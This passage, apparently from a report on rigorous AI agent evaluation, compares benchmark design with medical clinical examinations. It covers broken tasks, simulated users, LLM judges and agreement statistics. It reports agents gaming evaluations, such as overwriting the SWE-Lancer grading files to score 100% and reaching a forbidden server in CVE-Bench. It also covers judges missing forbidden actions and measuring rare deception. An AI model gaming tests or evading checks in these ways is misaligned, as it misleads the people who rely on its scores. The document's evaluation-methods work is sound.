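Filling the right cell doesn't help if an agent can pass the task without the skill. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound task:

- *Task validity:* an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the testers want to measure. Shortcuts and impossible tasks both break this condition.
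- *Outcome validity:* the grader passes a run if, and only if, the agent completed the task. A grader can break this condition by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work.

The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how their builders reported results.

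An agent can pass some of the original τ-bench tasks by doing nothing, because the correct response is to refuse a request, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. These tasks make up 38% of the airline set, so an agent that sent only empty replies scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored about 35%. Zhu and colleagues use this example to illustrate poor task validity but also list it under failed outcome checks, and testers can fix it by changing either the tasks or the grader. They can pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, or they can have the grader check that the agent explained the refusal.

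In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, agents could overwrite the files that graded them and score 100% without solving anything. In KernelBench, where agents write programs for graphics chips, the tests varied the numbers fed into each program but never the shape of the data, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. OSWorld's browser tasks used live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score by 28 points. Because such errors can raise or lower scores, nobody can correct for them by assuming that benchmark scores are a bit too high.

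The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and works out its contents from the delay. The grader checked only whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command somewhere it would never run. This inflated scores by about 33 points. The researchers found a second fault during trial runs, when agents passed one type of attack every time because they were reaching a supposedly forbidden server from inside the test network.

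### Two audits of coding tasks

The largest audits so far examined tasks taken from real work rather than written as tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes bug reports from open-source software projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and the grader runs tests that came with the human programmer's solution. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

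In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes going back to 138 of the 500, all problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they demanded details of one particular solution. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the bug report, so it rejected correct fixes that used any other name.
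- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for things the description never requested. The programmer behind one fix had solved three problems at once. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

These percentages apply only to the audited problems and amount to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier error rate estimate of 5% to 10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's count may still be low, because it audited only problems that a model often failed and so was unlikely to find tests that accept bad code. Zhu and colleagues cite a separate finding that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix.

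The audit also shows why testers shouldn't delete every task that models fail. About 40% of the audited problems had no serious fault, so deleting them all would have removed many of the best tests of a strong model.

OpenAI also found that some of the tasks were in models' training data. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider set of projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

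OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents investigated each of these several times before a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

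The reviewers found overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, descriptions that pointed toward the wrong behavior, and tests that let incomplete fixes through. The two reviews disagreed most about the last kind. The engineers applied that label to 9.4% of the benchmark, more than any other label, but the agent-assisted review applied it to only 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so some faults may remain there.

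A model can pass a broken task. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of the benchmark, the broken tasks it passes make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may pass them because the tests are too easy, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it has seen the answer. A rising score could therefore come partly from tasks that don't measure skill.

OpenAI has an interest in these results, since it can blame its own models' failures on faulty tests. But it also reported tests that inflate models' scores, and it withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It tells developers who still use the benchmark to examine the results carefully. It now wants experienced software developers to write new benchmarks specifically to test models, and it considers AI agents a good way to check tasks in bulk.

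This moves coding benchmarks closer to medical practice, where examiners write a station for the examination instead of taking a case from the ward. Programmers wrote the original bug reports for colleagues, who could ask what they meant, and the original tests only had to confirm one particular change. Tasks written for a benchmark can avoid unclear descriptions and tests that fit only one solution, though even a fair test can't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

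### Standardized patients and simulated users

When a task includes another person, that person's behavior is part of the task. Examiners therefore check standardized patients against their scripts. *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014) reports such a check for an Alberta examination that helped select foreign-trained doctors for residency posts. To test 142 candidates, the organizers ran several circuits in parallel and trained several people to play each patient. Two physicians watched recordings of six encounters per patient and marked each checklist item as done, partly done or not done. A third physician settled disagreements.

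The patients mostly got their words right, but their facial expressions and physical signs varied. Six people played a woman with acute abdominal pain, whose abdomen was supposed to look swollen. One performer achieved this in all six of her recorded encounters, while the other five rarely did. That performer also volunteered facts about the illness every time, although candidates were supposed to ask for them, so candidates on her circuit had an easier station than the others. Baig and colleagues didn't measure how much this changed anyone's marks, and poor camera angles made some items hard to judge. They cite earlier studies by Tamblyn, who found patients about 93% accurate overall but only 79% accurate on physical findings.

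Researchers can check a simulated user against its script in the same way. In *Enhancing Psychiatry Training Using an Agentic AI Simulated Consultation Tool*, AI patients showed 51 of 56 scripted behaviors and 105 of 110 scripted symptoms. Annotators in τ-Knowledge similarly checked simulated customers for errors. On this measure, simulated users do about as well as trained people, and they don't get tired. But a simulated customer that follows its script perfectly may still not talk like a real customer.

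In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much the simulated customer affects an agent's score, using τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Sonnet 4.5 may have been better at the role, or it may have seen the tasks in training. Either way, when two agents face different simulated customers, a difference in their scores could come from the customers rather than the agents.

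Next they replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did 4 tasks from a pool of 18, with three tasks at each of six difficulty levels. The researchers had set these levels by running each task five times with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants, close to its average of about 50% with simulated customers. The differences were larger at some difficulty levels. With the Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in 60% of simulated runs.

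Chance explains part of the first gap. An agent that passes a task one time in five will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the "never passed" group were probably easier than they looked. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, although each level had only three tasks.

To compare groups of users, Seshadri and colleagues calculated an average error:

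error = Σ_i w_i × |h_i − s_i|

Here h_i is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, s_i is the rate with simulated users, and w_i is the share of the human attempts at that level. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). For young Indian participants it was 18.9, compared with 13.0 for young SAE speakers. The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers than with SAE speakers, 39.4% of the time against 50.6%. Among people aged 55 and over the gap was wider, 33.4% against 52.1%, though the first figure comes from only 22 participants. The gap between dialects remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But all the SAE speakers recruited were white and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the study can't fully separate dialect from other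 differences between the groups.

Simulated customers used polite phrases like "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their turns, about twice as often as people did. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, where they blamed the user 62% of the time. An engineer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and overlook its trouble with customers who are vague or misunderstand it.

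That last comparison needs some caution, because the human participants were also playing a part. They read instructions about what to return or exchange, and some of their "user errors" may have come from misreading those instructions, whereas a real customer already knows which shoes she wants to send back. The study also tested only one agent, from 2024, in one kind of shop, and newer agents might cope better with unclear customers.

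Seshadri and colleagues recommend testing with several simulated users, checking the results against a varied group of people, and stating the simulation's limits. They also found that telling simulated customers to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups with the largest gaps. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) applies the same basic design to all 165 airline and retail tasks, replacing the simulated user with people but keeping the same agent and grader. A company can do this on a smaller scale with a few dozen tasks and some of its own customers.

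### Four checks before using a task

Testers can catch many of these faults before they evaluate a single agent.

1. *Run a null agent.* Have one agent do nothing and another list everything in the database. If either passes, change the task or the grader. This check would have caught the 38% problem in τ-bench within minutes.
2. *Run a known-good solution.* If the grader rejects it, something is broken. Then try a second correct solution that takes a different route. The human fixes in SWE-bench pass their own tests, so running them alone would never have revealed the tests that demanded a particular function name. Medical examiners have a similar tool in the stand-in candidates described in *Standardized examinees*, which help them find out what influences scores. Repeat this check whenever the environment changes, because a task that worked last year may depend on a website that has since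 moved its buttons.
3. *Have an expert attempt the task.* The expert should get the agent's instructions, tools and time limit, and should not have seen the solution. If the expert fails, find out why before blaming any agent for failing. The attempt may also reveal a missing tool or a correct answer that the task's author never considered.
4. *Give the instructions to a second reader.* Ask someone who hasn't seen the grader to list everything a complete solution must do, then compare the list with what the grader checks. For the SWE-bench task with three fixes, the reader would have listed one. If the reader lists something that the grader never checks, an agent can pass without doing it.

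## Scoring performances with people, programs and models

A sound task still needs a grader that can tell good work from bad. Evaluation designers have to decide whether to score with a checklist of actions or an overall judgment, how many graders to use, and whether to grade only the result or also how the candidate reached it. Medical examinations have produced decades of data on checklists and on strict and lenient examiners. Agent evaluators also use programs and language models as graders, which make different mistakes than people do.

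### Checklists and overall judgments

An examiner can tick off actions on a checklist or give a *global rating* of the whole performance, perhaps on a scale from "fail" to "good". Many examiners now use *domain ratings*, separate marks for a few broad qualities such as communication and knowledge. A checklist leaves less to the examiner's opinion and makes a disputed mark easier to defend, but a rating lets the examiner credit good work that the station's author didn't anticipate.

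*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) provides the best-known evidence against checklists. Experienced family physicians scored lower than residents and medical students on checklists but higher on ratings. The usual explanation is that experienced doctors reach a diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions and lose marks for skipping questions they didn't need to ask.

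That study used only two psychiatry stations. In 2019 Wood and Pugh compared checklists and ratings at 27 stations, with internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. Both kinds of score rose equally with training at 13 stations. The ratings rose without the checklist scores at only one. Wood and Pugh advise examiners to choose a method by the purpose of the examination. But their most senior candidates were still residents, so checklists may still penalize doctors with many years of practice.

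For students, the choice between checklists and domain-based ratings may matter little. Mahmoud (2023), in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, had examiners in Riyadh score 71 final-year students both ways at three stations each. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.86 and were about equally consistent across stations. But the same examiner gave both scores, so a good first impression could have raised both, which examiners call the *halo effect*.

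The scoring method can also change how candidates behave. Mahmoud cites a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions, while those who expected ratings asked more open ones and paid more attention to the patient. Each group did better on the method it expected.

Earlier research on physical examinations, cited in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014), found that checklists limited to items that help tell one diagnosis from another gave more generalizable scores than checklists that rewarded thoroughness. An airline could likewise score whether its agent checked the fare rules before a refund and leave out whether it repeated the customer's request.

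### Strict and lenient examiners

Doctors call strict examiners "hawks" and lenient ones "doves". You can't identify them from their average marks, because a low average may only mean that the examiner saw weak candidates.

In *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006) got around this problem in the clinical examination of Britain's Royal Colleges of Physicians. Two examiners watch each encounter and mark it independently. If one regularly gives lower marks than the other for the same performances, that examiner is stricter. Examiners also change partners between sittings, so researchers can compare two examiners who have never worked together by comparing each with a colleague who has worked with both.

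McManus and colleagues compared the severity of 1,259 examiners on one scale. Of the variation that their model attributed to candidates, stations and examiners, 87% came from candidates and 12% from examiner severity. Adjusting marks for severity would have changed the result for about 400 of the 10,145 candidate doctors (4%). The researchers preferred to pair strict examiners with lenient ones, so that marks wouldn't need adjusting.

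An examiner's severity can matter much more when each station has only one examiner. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, analyzed 442 sittings of an 18-station examination for foreign-trained doctors who want to work in Britain. Differences between examiners accounted for 15.9% of the variation in station scores, more than the 11.4% from differences between candidates.

The examination still works fairly well because candidates meet a new examiner at every station. In Homer's data, examiner severity has a standard deviation of 0.98 points on a 12-point scale, compared with 0.83 for candidates' ability. If one examiner marked a candidate at all 18 stations, that examiner's full severity would carry into the candidate's average. With 18 different examiners, strict and lenient marks partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their average severity falls to 0.98/√18, or 0.23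 points.

Rotation cannot remove a difference between two circuits that have separate sets of examiners. *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* describes a remedy in which the organizers film a few candidates at every station and examiners from all the circuits score the same videos. If one circuit's examiners give those videos lower marks, the organizers can adjust for it.

The size of the problem varies a lot between examinations. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a communication test in which examiner severity accounted for 44% of the variation and student ability for 10.3%. Examiners can also differ in how far apart they place weak and strong candidates. *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs* (Homer, 2023) attributed 7% of score variation to this difference and another 34% to severity.

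A second examiner at the same station lets organizers compare how harshly examiners mark, but that examiner may be more useful at an extra station. In the Hot Cases, examiners at the same bedside gave similar marks, but candidates' marks on one patient did not closely match their marks on another.

Judging models also differ in severity. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) used two, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemini family, to score the same 2,070 agent runs. The two judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order but gave different absolute scores. If testers score last year's agent with one judge and this year's with another, any apparent progress may come from the change of judge. Testers should therefore use the same judges for every agent in a comparison, and when they replace a judge, they should rescore some old runs with the new one.

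### Grading the result or the route

A program that checks the final result is cheap to run and accepts any route to the right answer. It also scores the same result the same way every time, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Caban gives the example of a grader that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France. It always passes "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." Programs can also reject good work. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of 1,302 web-agent runs in which rule-based graders reported less success than human experts did.

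Checking only the result can also hide a bad process. Im cites another study of airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agents' changes to the database broke the airline's policy even though the final database was correct. For example, an agent might issue a refund without checking who is asking. If the simulated customer happens to be the right person, the final database is still correct and the agent passes. In real use, skipping that check would let a stranger take the money.

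Some evaluators therefore also score the steps an agent takes. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks, a model identifies the agent's subgoal at each step and assesses whether it is feasible and whether the agent is making progress. Evaluators can use these assessments to find where a failed run went wrong. But scoring against a detailed list of expected steps can penalize an agent that finds a shorter route, much as the psychiatry checklists seem to have penalized experienced doctors.

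A reasonable compromise is to have a program check the result and to score only the parts of the process that matter however the agent completes the task. The airline would require an identity check before any refund but wouldn't care whether the agent looked up the booking or the fare rules first. A program can also use the log of tool calls to check that the identity check came before the refund. People or judging models can then grade what rules can't easily capture, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly.

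### Agreement beyond chance

Testers who use people or models as graders usually report how often two graders agree. This percentage can be misleading when most runs pass.

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 85 | 5 |
| First grader fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 transcripts. But each grader passes 90% of the runs, so they would often agree even if they assigned their passes at random. They would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the runs and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieve:

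κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This one is low because, as the table shows, each grader failed ten runs but they both failed only five of the same runs. If the airline mainly wants to find bad runs, these graders are much less dependable than you might expect from 90% agreement.

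Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the graders had both passed 45 runs, both failed 45 and disagreed on the other 10, with each grader passing five of them, they would still agree on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Testers should publish the whole table so that readers can see where the graders disagree.

Other designs need other statistics. Caban recommends choosing one by the number of graders and the type of score.

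| Graders | Type of score | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| The same two on every run | Categories, such as pass or fail | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two on every run | Ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| The same two on every run | Continuous | Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement |
| Three or more, same number per run | Categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more, same number per run | Ordered or continuous | Krippendorff's alpha |
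| Number of graders varies, or scores are missing | Any | Krippendorff's alpha |

On an ordered scale, the statistic should count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, which ordinary kappa doesn't do. None of these statistics suits repeated runs of a single judge, which measure the judge's consistency. Caban found four papers that presented this consistency as agreement between raters.

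Caban's survey covers 55 papers from 2022 to 2026. He says that 26 of them report no chance-corrected agreement figure, but his table lists another five that report only a raw percentage, which brings the total to 31. Some of these papers didn't need such a figure, because five of the 55 didn't rate anything and others used only programs as graders. Caban also chose papers to illustrate particular failures, so the survey can't show how common the problem is across the field.

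The survey also provides some evidence about using models as judges, because three models coded the same papers as Caban. Agreement among the four raters (alpha) was 0.83 on which statistic a paper reported, but only 0.54 on whether that statistic suited the paper's design. The models were also supposed to quote the sentence behind each code, and 8% to 10% of those quotations did not appear in the paper. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* guards against this on some of its measures by checking that the tool calls and quotes a judge cites appear in the run.

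Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, accepts an alpha of 0.67 for tentative conclusions but wants 0.80 for firm ones. Caban would require 0.80 for any score that decides whether a model is released.

### How judging models compare with people

Judges do best on narrow questions with clear answers. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judging model and a human agreed on about 96% of 941 decisions about runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the judging model disagreed with each other about as often as either did with the human.

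*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) had three people label each of 200 runs by coding agents. Model judges agreed well with the majority of these labelers on questions such as whether an agent had damaged its environment. The models had more trouble deciding whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking everything the agent did through a long log.

Judging the quality of professional work is harder, even for people. The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet, take a professional seven hours on average. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts in the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without being told who or what had made them. Each comparison took more than an hour. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

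The five-point gap looks small partly because neither figure is corrected for chance. If the graders chose between two equally likely answers, 71% agreement would be a kappa of 0.42 and 66% a kappa of 0.32. Ties would lower the agreement expected by chance, so both kappas would be higher. The experts may also have recognized some of the models, since OpenAI's often used long dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

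Comparing two pieces of work can be easier than scoring each one, but it introduces a bias toward the one shown first. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 350,000 judgments from nine judging models. The judges' bias for or against particular systems distorted the results much less when they picked the better of two answers than when they scored each answer separately. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Testers can balance this out by showing each pair in both orders, but they still get only a ranking, which, as with ImageNet, can't support a decision to release.

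The newest of these studies, from November 2026, compares model judges with other graders on τ²-bench. Im ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations and scored each one in several ways. When the judging model read the same transcript twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own check of the final database on only 56.2% of runs.

In one run, the agent canceled a reservation at a customer's request, although the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. Two human annotators labeled 120 runs and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, whether or not it had the policy or the full transcript. A stronger judging model passed 6 of the 11. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

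A simple program caught all 11 without failing this way. It compared whether the task required a database change with whether the agent made one. But it used the benchmark's answer key to determine which tasks required a change, and an airline doesn't have that answer for a new customer. The program also doesn't check whether the agent changed the right booking. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate. A judge that misses 6 of them could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

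Testers can also measure a judge's repeatability incorrectly. In Anand's study, 99.8% of repeated requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, which would have made any judge look perfectly consistent.

Testing companies already have ways to monitor human graders. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) describes training raters, testing them before they start, having two raters score a sample of answers, and mixing in answers that experts have already scored. Casabianca and colleagues argue that scoring by language models needs more evidence than older automated methods, because it is hard to see how the model arrives at a score. An airline could keep a set of transcripts that its staff have graded, including polite failures and unusual successes, and test every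 new judge on them.

Checking a judge against people works only if those people agree on the right grades. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of chatbot replies about mental health, and their agreement (alpha) was −0.20, slightly worse than chance. When raters disagree this much, testers need to define "safe" more clearly before they can check a judge against them.

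### When judges make the same mistakes

High agreement between judges can come from a shared bias. Suppose two judges each grade 100 runs and each get 10 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 82 runs: 81 that both get right and one that both get wrong. If they make the same 10 mistakes, they will agree on all 100, even though neither judge is more accurate than before.

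Judge models from the same company probably make similar mistakes, so if one scores a performance too highly because it ends politely, others from the same family may well do so too. Anand found that judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, after adjusting for differences in how they used the scale. Three judges from the same company therefore provide less evidence than three independent judges.

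Judges can also favor particular agents. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research showing that models recognize and prefer their own writing, and later work suggesting that they prefer any text that seems familiar. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, had judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same 2,996 runs. Compared with the average of the other two judges, OpenAI's judge reported a hijacking rate 1.0 percentage point lower for OpenAI's GPT agents and 1.5 points higher for all other agents. The difference is small compared with the gaps between agents in that study, but it could reverse the ranking of two agents with close scores. Running more tasks wouldn't remove it, because the judge would favor the same agents on the new tasks.

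Using judges from several companies helps, but the judges can still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. A panel also doesn't always grade better than a single model. In one comparison that Caban cites, a panel of three models agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.43, while a single model reached 0.57. The two humans agreed with each other at 0.84. To find a bias that all the judges share, testers need evidence from outside the panel, such as human grades or a record of what the agent actually changed.

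### Caban's formula for combining errors

An evaluation can have faulty tasks, unrealistic simulated users and unreliable graders all at once. Caban proposes a limit on its overall validity:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is the quality of the tasks, V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real users, and V₃ is the quality of the grading. Each is on a scale from 0 to 1. With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the limit is 0.42. Caban calls the formula an unproven heuristic. The formula assumes that the three kinds of failure are independent.

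The result depends heavily on that assumption. If each value is the share of 100 runs without that kind of fault, then 30 runs have a bad task, 20 have an unrealistic customer and 25 have a wrong grade. If the faults are independent, about 42 runs have none of them. But complicated bookings might cause all three. If the faults overlap as much as possible, they affect only 30 runs and leave 70 sound. If they never overlap, only 25 runs are sound. The product is therefore one possible value between 25% and 70%, and the true figure can be well above Caban's "upper bound".

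Caban discusses dependence in only one direction. He warns that when one company's models write the tasks, play the customers and grade the runs, estimates taken from other evaluations will be too optimistic. That is a good reason to use models from different companies, but it doesn't make the product an upper limit.

The product of these numbers is also hard to interpret. Caban measures grading by an agreement statistic such as kappa, and two graders who agree on 90% of runs can have a kappa of 0.44 or 0.80 depending on how many runs fail. That difference alone would nearly double the limit. He considers V₃ undefined for a program that applies one rule, and he doesn't calculate a total for any of the five benchmark setups he examines. The formula is still a useful reminder to check all three parts, but testers should report the results separately.

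### Grading rare behavior

A grader that seems accurate can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose testers want to know how often an agent deceives its user, and it really does so in 1% of runs. Their judge catches 90% of the deceptive runs (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 97% of the honest ones (its *specificity*). In 10,000 runs:

- 100 are deceptive, and the judge flags 90 of them.
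- 9,900 are honest, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of them, or 297.

The judge raises 387 flags, of which 90, or about 23%, are correct. Counting every flag as deception would give a deception rate of 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. Most of the flags are wrong because honest runs are so common that a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the deceptive runs together.

The flags still help people decide what to read. People can check 387 transcripts much more easily than 10,000, and they would find 90 of the 100 deceptive runs. They should also read a random sample of the runs the judge cleared, because reading only the flagged ones would never reveal the deceptive runs it missed.

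A second judge could do some of this checking if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. With the same accuracy, it would confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and only about 9 of the 297 false ones, so 90% of the confirmed flags would be correct. If it instead repeated half of the first judge's false flags, only about 35% would be correct. A second model from the same family might add little, because it may make many of the same mistakes.

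Testers can also estimate the true rate from the flags if they know how accurate the judge is:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate) = (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.01

For rare behavior, this correction requires a precise estimate of the false-flag rate. If the judge wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest runs instead of 3%, the same 387 flags would imply a true rate of only 0.4%. Testing the judge on 200 honest runs couldn't distinguish 3% from 3.5%, because the margin of error would be about plus or minus 2.4 percentage points.

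## Why success on one task says little about the next

Even a fair task with an accurate grader shows only how a candidate did on that task. If an airline's AI agent rebooks one customer correctly, the airline still needs to know how likely the agent is to help the next one. In the 1970s, researchers studying a similar question about doctors expected good problem solvers to do well on most problems.

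### The search for a general skill

Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka published the best-known of these studies in 1978. Their idea came from early computer science, where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had proposed that people solve problems with general methods that work on any subject. According to *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* (Servant-Miklos, 2018), Elstein and his colleagues hoped to show that doctors have such methods and that experts use them better than novices.

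Researchers watched experienced doctors and students examine standardized patients while thinking aloud. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) describes what they and a group at McMaster University in Canada found. Both doctors and students thought of several possible diagnoses within a few minutes, then gathered facts to test them. The doctors' early guesses were better than the students', but no faster or more numerous. Success on one case barely predicted success on another, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

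A correlation of 0.2 between doctors' results on two cases is weak. If half of all doctors solve each case, a doctor who solved the first has a 60% chance of solving the second, compared with 40% for a doctor who failed the first.

Elstein called this "content specificity" because he thought success depended on what a doctor knew about the particular disease. The term "case specificity" describes the same pattern without assuming a cause.

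Belief in a general skill lasted longer in teaching. McMaster rebuilt its medical course around problem-solving between 1977 and 1984. It dropped that approach in 1993, after many of its students failed the national examination.

### From one long case to many short ones

Case specificity is a strong argument against the long case. A second examiner or an extra half hour at the bedside shows more about how the candidate handles that patient, but little about how they would handle another. Harden's group had introduced stations in 1975, mainly to make examinations fairer, and the later finding of case specificity showed why the number of stations mattered. A candidate who knows little about asthma may do badly at one station out of sixteen, and good and bad luck partly cancel out at the other stations.

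Later examinations, including the Hot Cases, showed the same pattern. *Content specificity and oral certification examinations* reports that in Canada's 1992 oral examinations in internal medicine, examiners agreed reasonably well with each other, but consistency between the morning and afternoon sessions was only 0.30 to 0.47.

Even among experienced doctors, performance on one task can be a poor predictor of performance on the next. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) tested 18 anesthesiologists with an average of eight years in practice. Each took charge of two simulated emergencies, such as a toxic reaction to a local anesthetic and hidden bleeding during surgery. The correlation between two raters' scores for the same performance was 0.69 for teamwork and communication and 0.57 for technical skill, but the correlations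 between doctors' scores in the two emergencies were only 0.21 and 0.22. With 18 doctors, the true correlation between emergencies could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, although the estimates fit earlier research. Sinz and colleagues calculated that a reliability of 0.7 would require more than 20 scenarios, and that adding raters would hardly help.

Teamwork and communication carried over from case to case no better than technical skill here. *Assessing clinical communication skills in physicians* also found that candidates' performance on all 13 items of a communication checklist varied substantially between cases. An airline therefore shouldn't assume that an agent that explains one refusal clearly will do the same with the next.

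### What causes the low correlations

Researchers agree that success on one task is a weak predictor of success on the next, but they disagree about the cause. Test designers need to know the cause to decide whether to add new cases, more questions about each case, or repeated attempts.

*Knowledge and clinical problem-solving* (Norman, Tugwell and colleagues, 1985) tested Elstein's explanation by giving residents and students a series of simulated patients with systematically varied medical content. If knowledge of the disease were the whole explanation, people should do about equally well on two presentations of the same problem, but three of the four scores had low correlations between such presentations. None of the four was related to results on a multiple-choice test about the same diagnoses.

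*How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) examined variation within cases, using three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each examination had about 35 written cases, with questions about gathering information, diagnosis or treatment. About 80% of the measurement error came from differences between questions on the same case. For example, one student might diagnose a patient correctly but choose the wrong treatment, while another does the reverse. "Case specificity" may therefore be a misleading name.

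In the same study, two or three questions per case worked best for a fixed amount of examination time, which doesn't support asking many questions about a few cases. Reliability ranged only from 0.54 to 0.58 across the designs, though.

Case specificity is the extent to which students do better or worse at particular stations than their overall ability would predict. On the first day of the Korean OSCE studied in *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022), it made up 2.6% of the variation, compared with 1.45% for overall differences between students. Park, Lee and colleagues still recommend adding checklist items rather than stations, pointing out that differences between cases made up at most 2% of the variation. But that figure measures only how much the stations differed in difficulty.

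Another 42.6% came from variation in each student's performance from one checklist item to the next, together with unexplained error. This averages out over 163 items, while the 2.6% from case specificity averages out over only eight stations. Dividing each figure by the number of items or stations gives about 0.26 for the items and 0.33 for the stations, so the stations contributed more of the error in students' final scores despite their smaller percentage. Stations cost more than checklist items, so Park and colleagues' advice may still make sense on a tight budget, but extra items can't reduce the error that comes from having only eight stations.

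The station matters more in other examinations. In a French OSCE described in *Applying generalized theory to optimize the quality*, differences in how students did at particular stations made up 28% to 43% of the variation, depending on the type of score, compared with 8% to 14% for overall differences between students. That analysis covered only 73 students and three stations.

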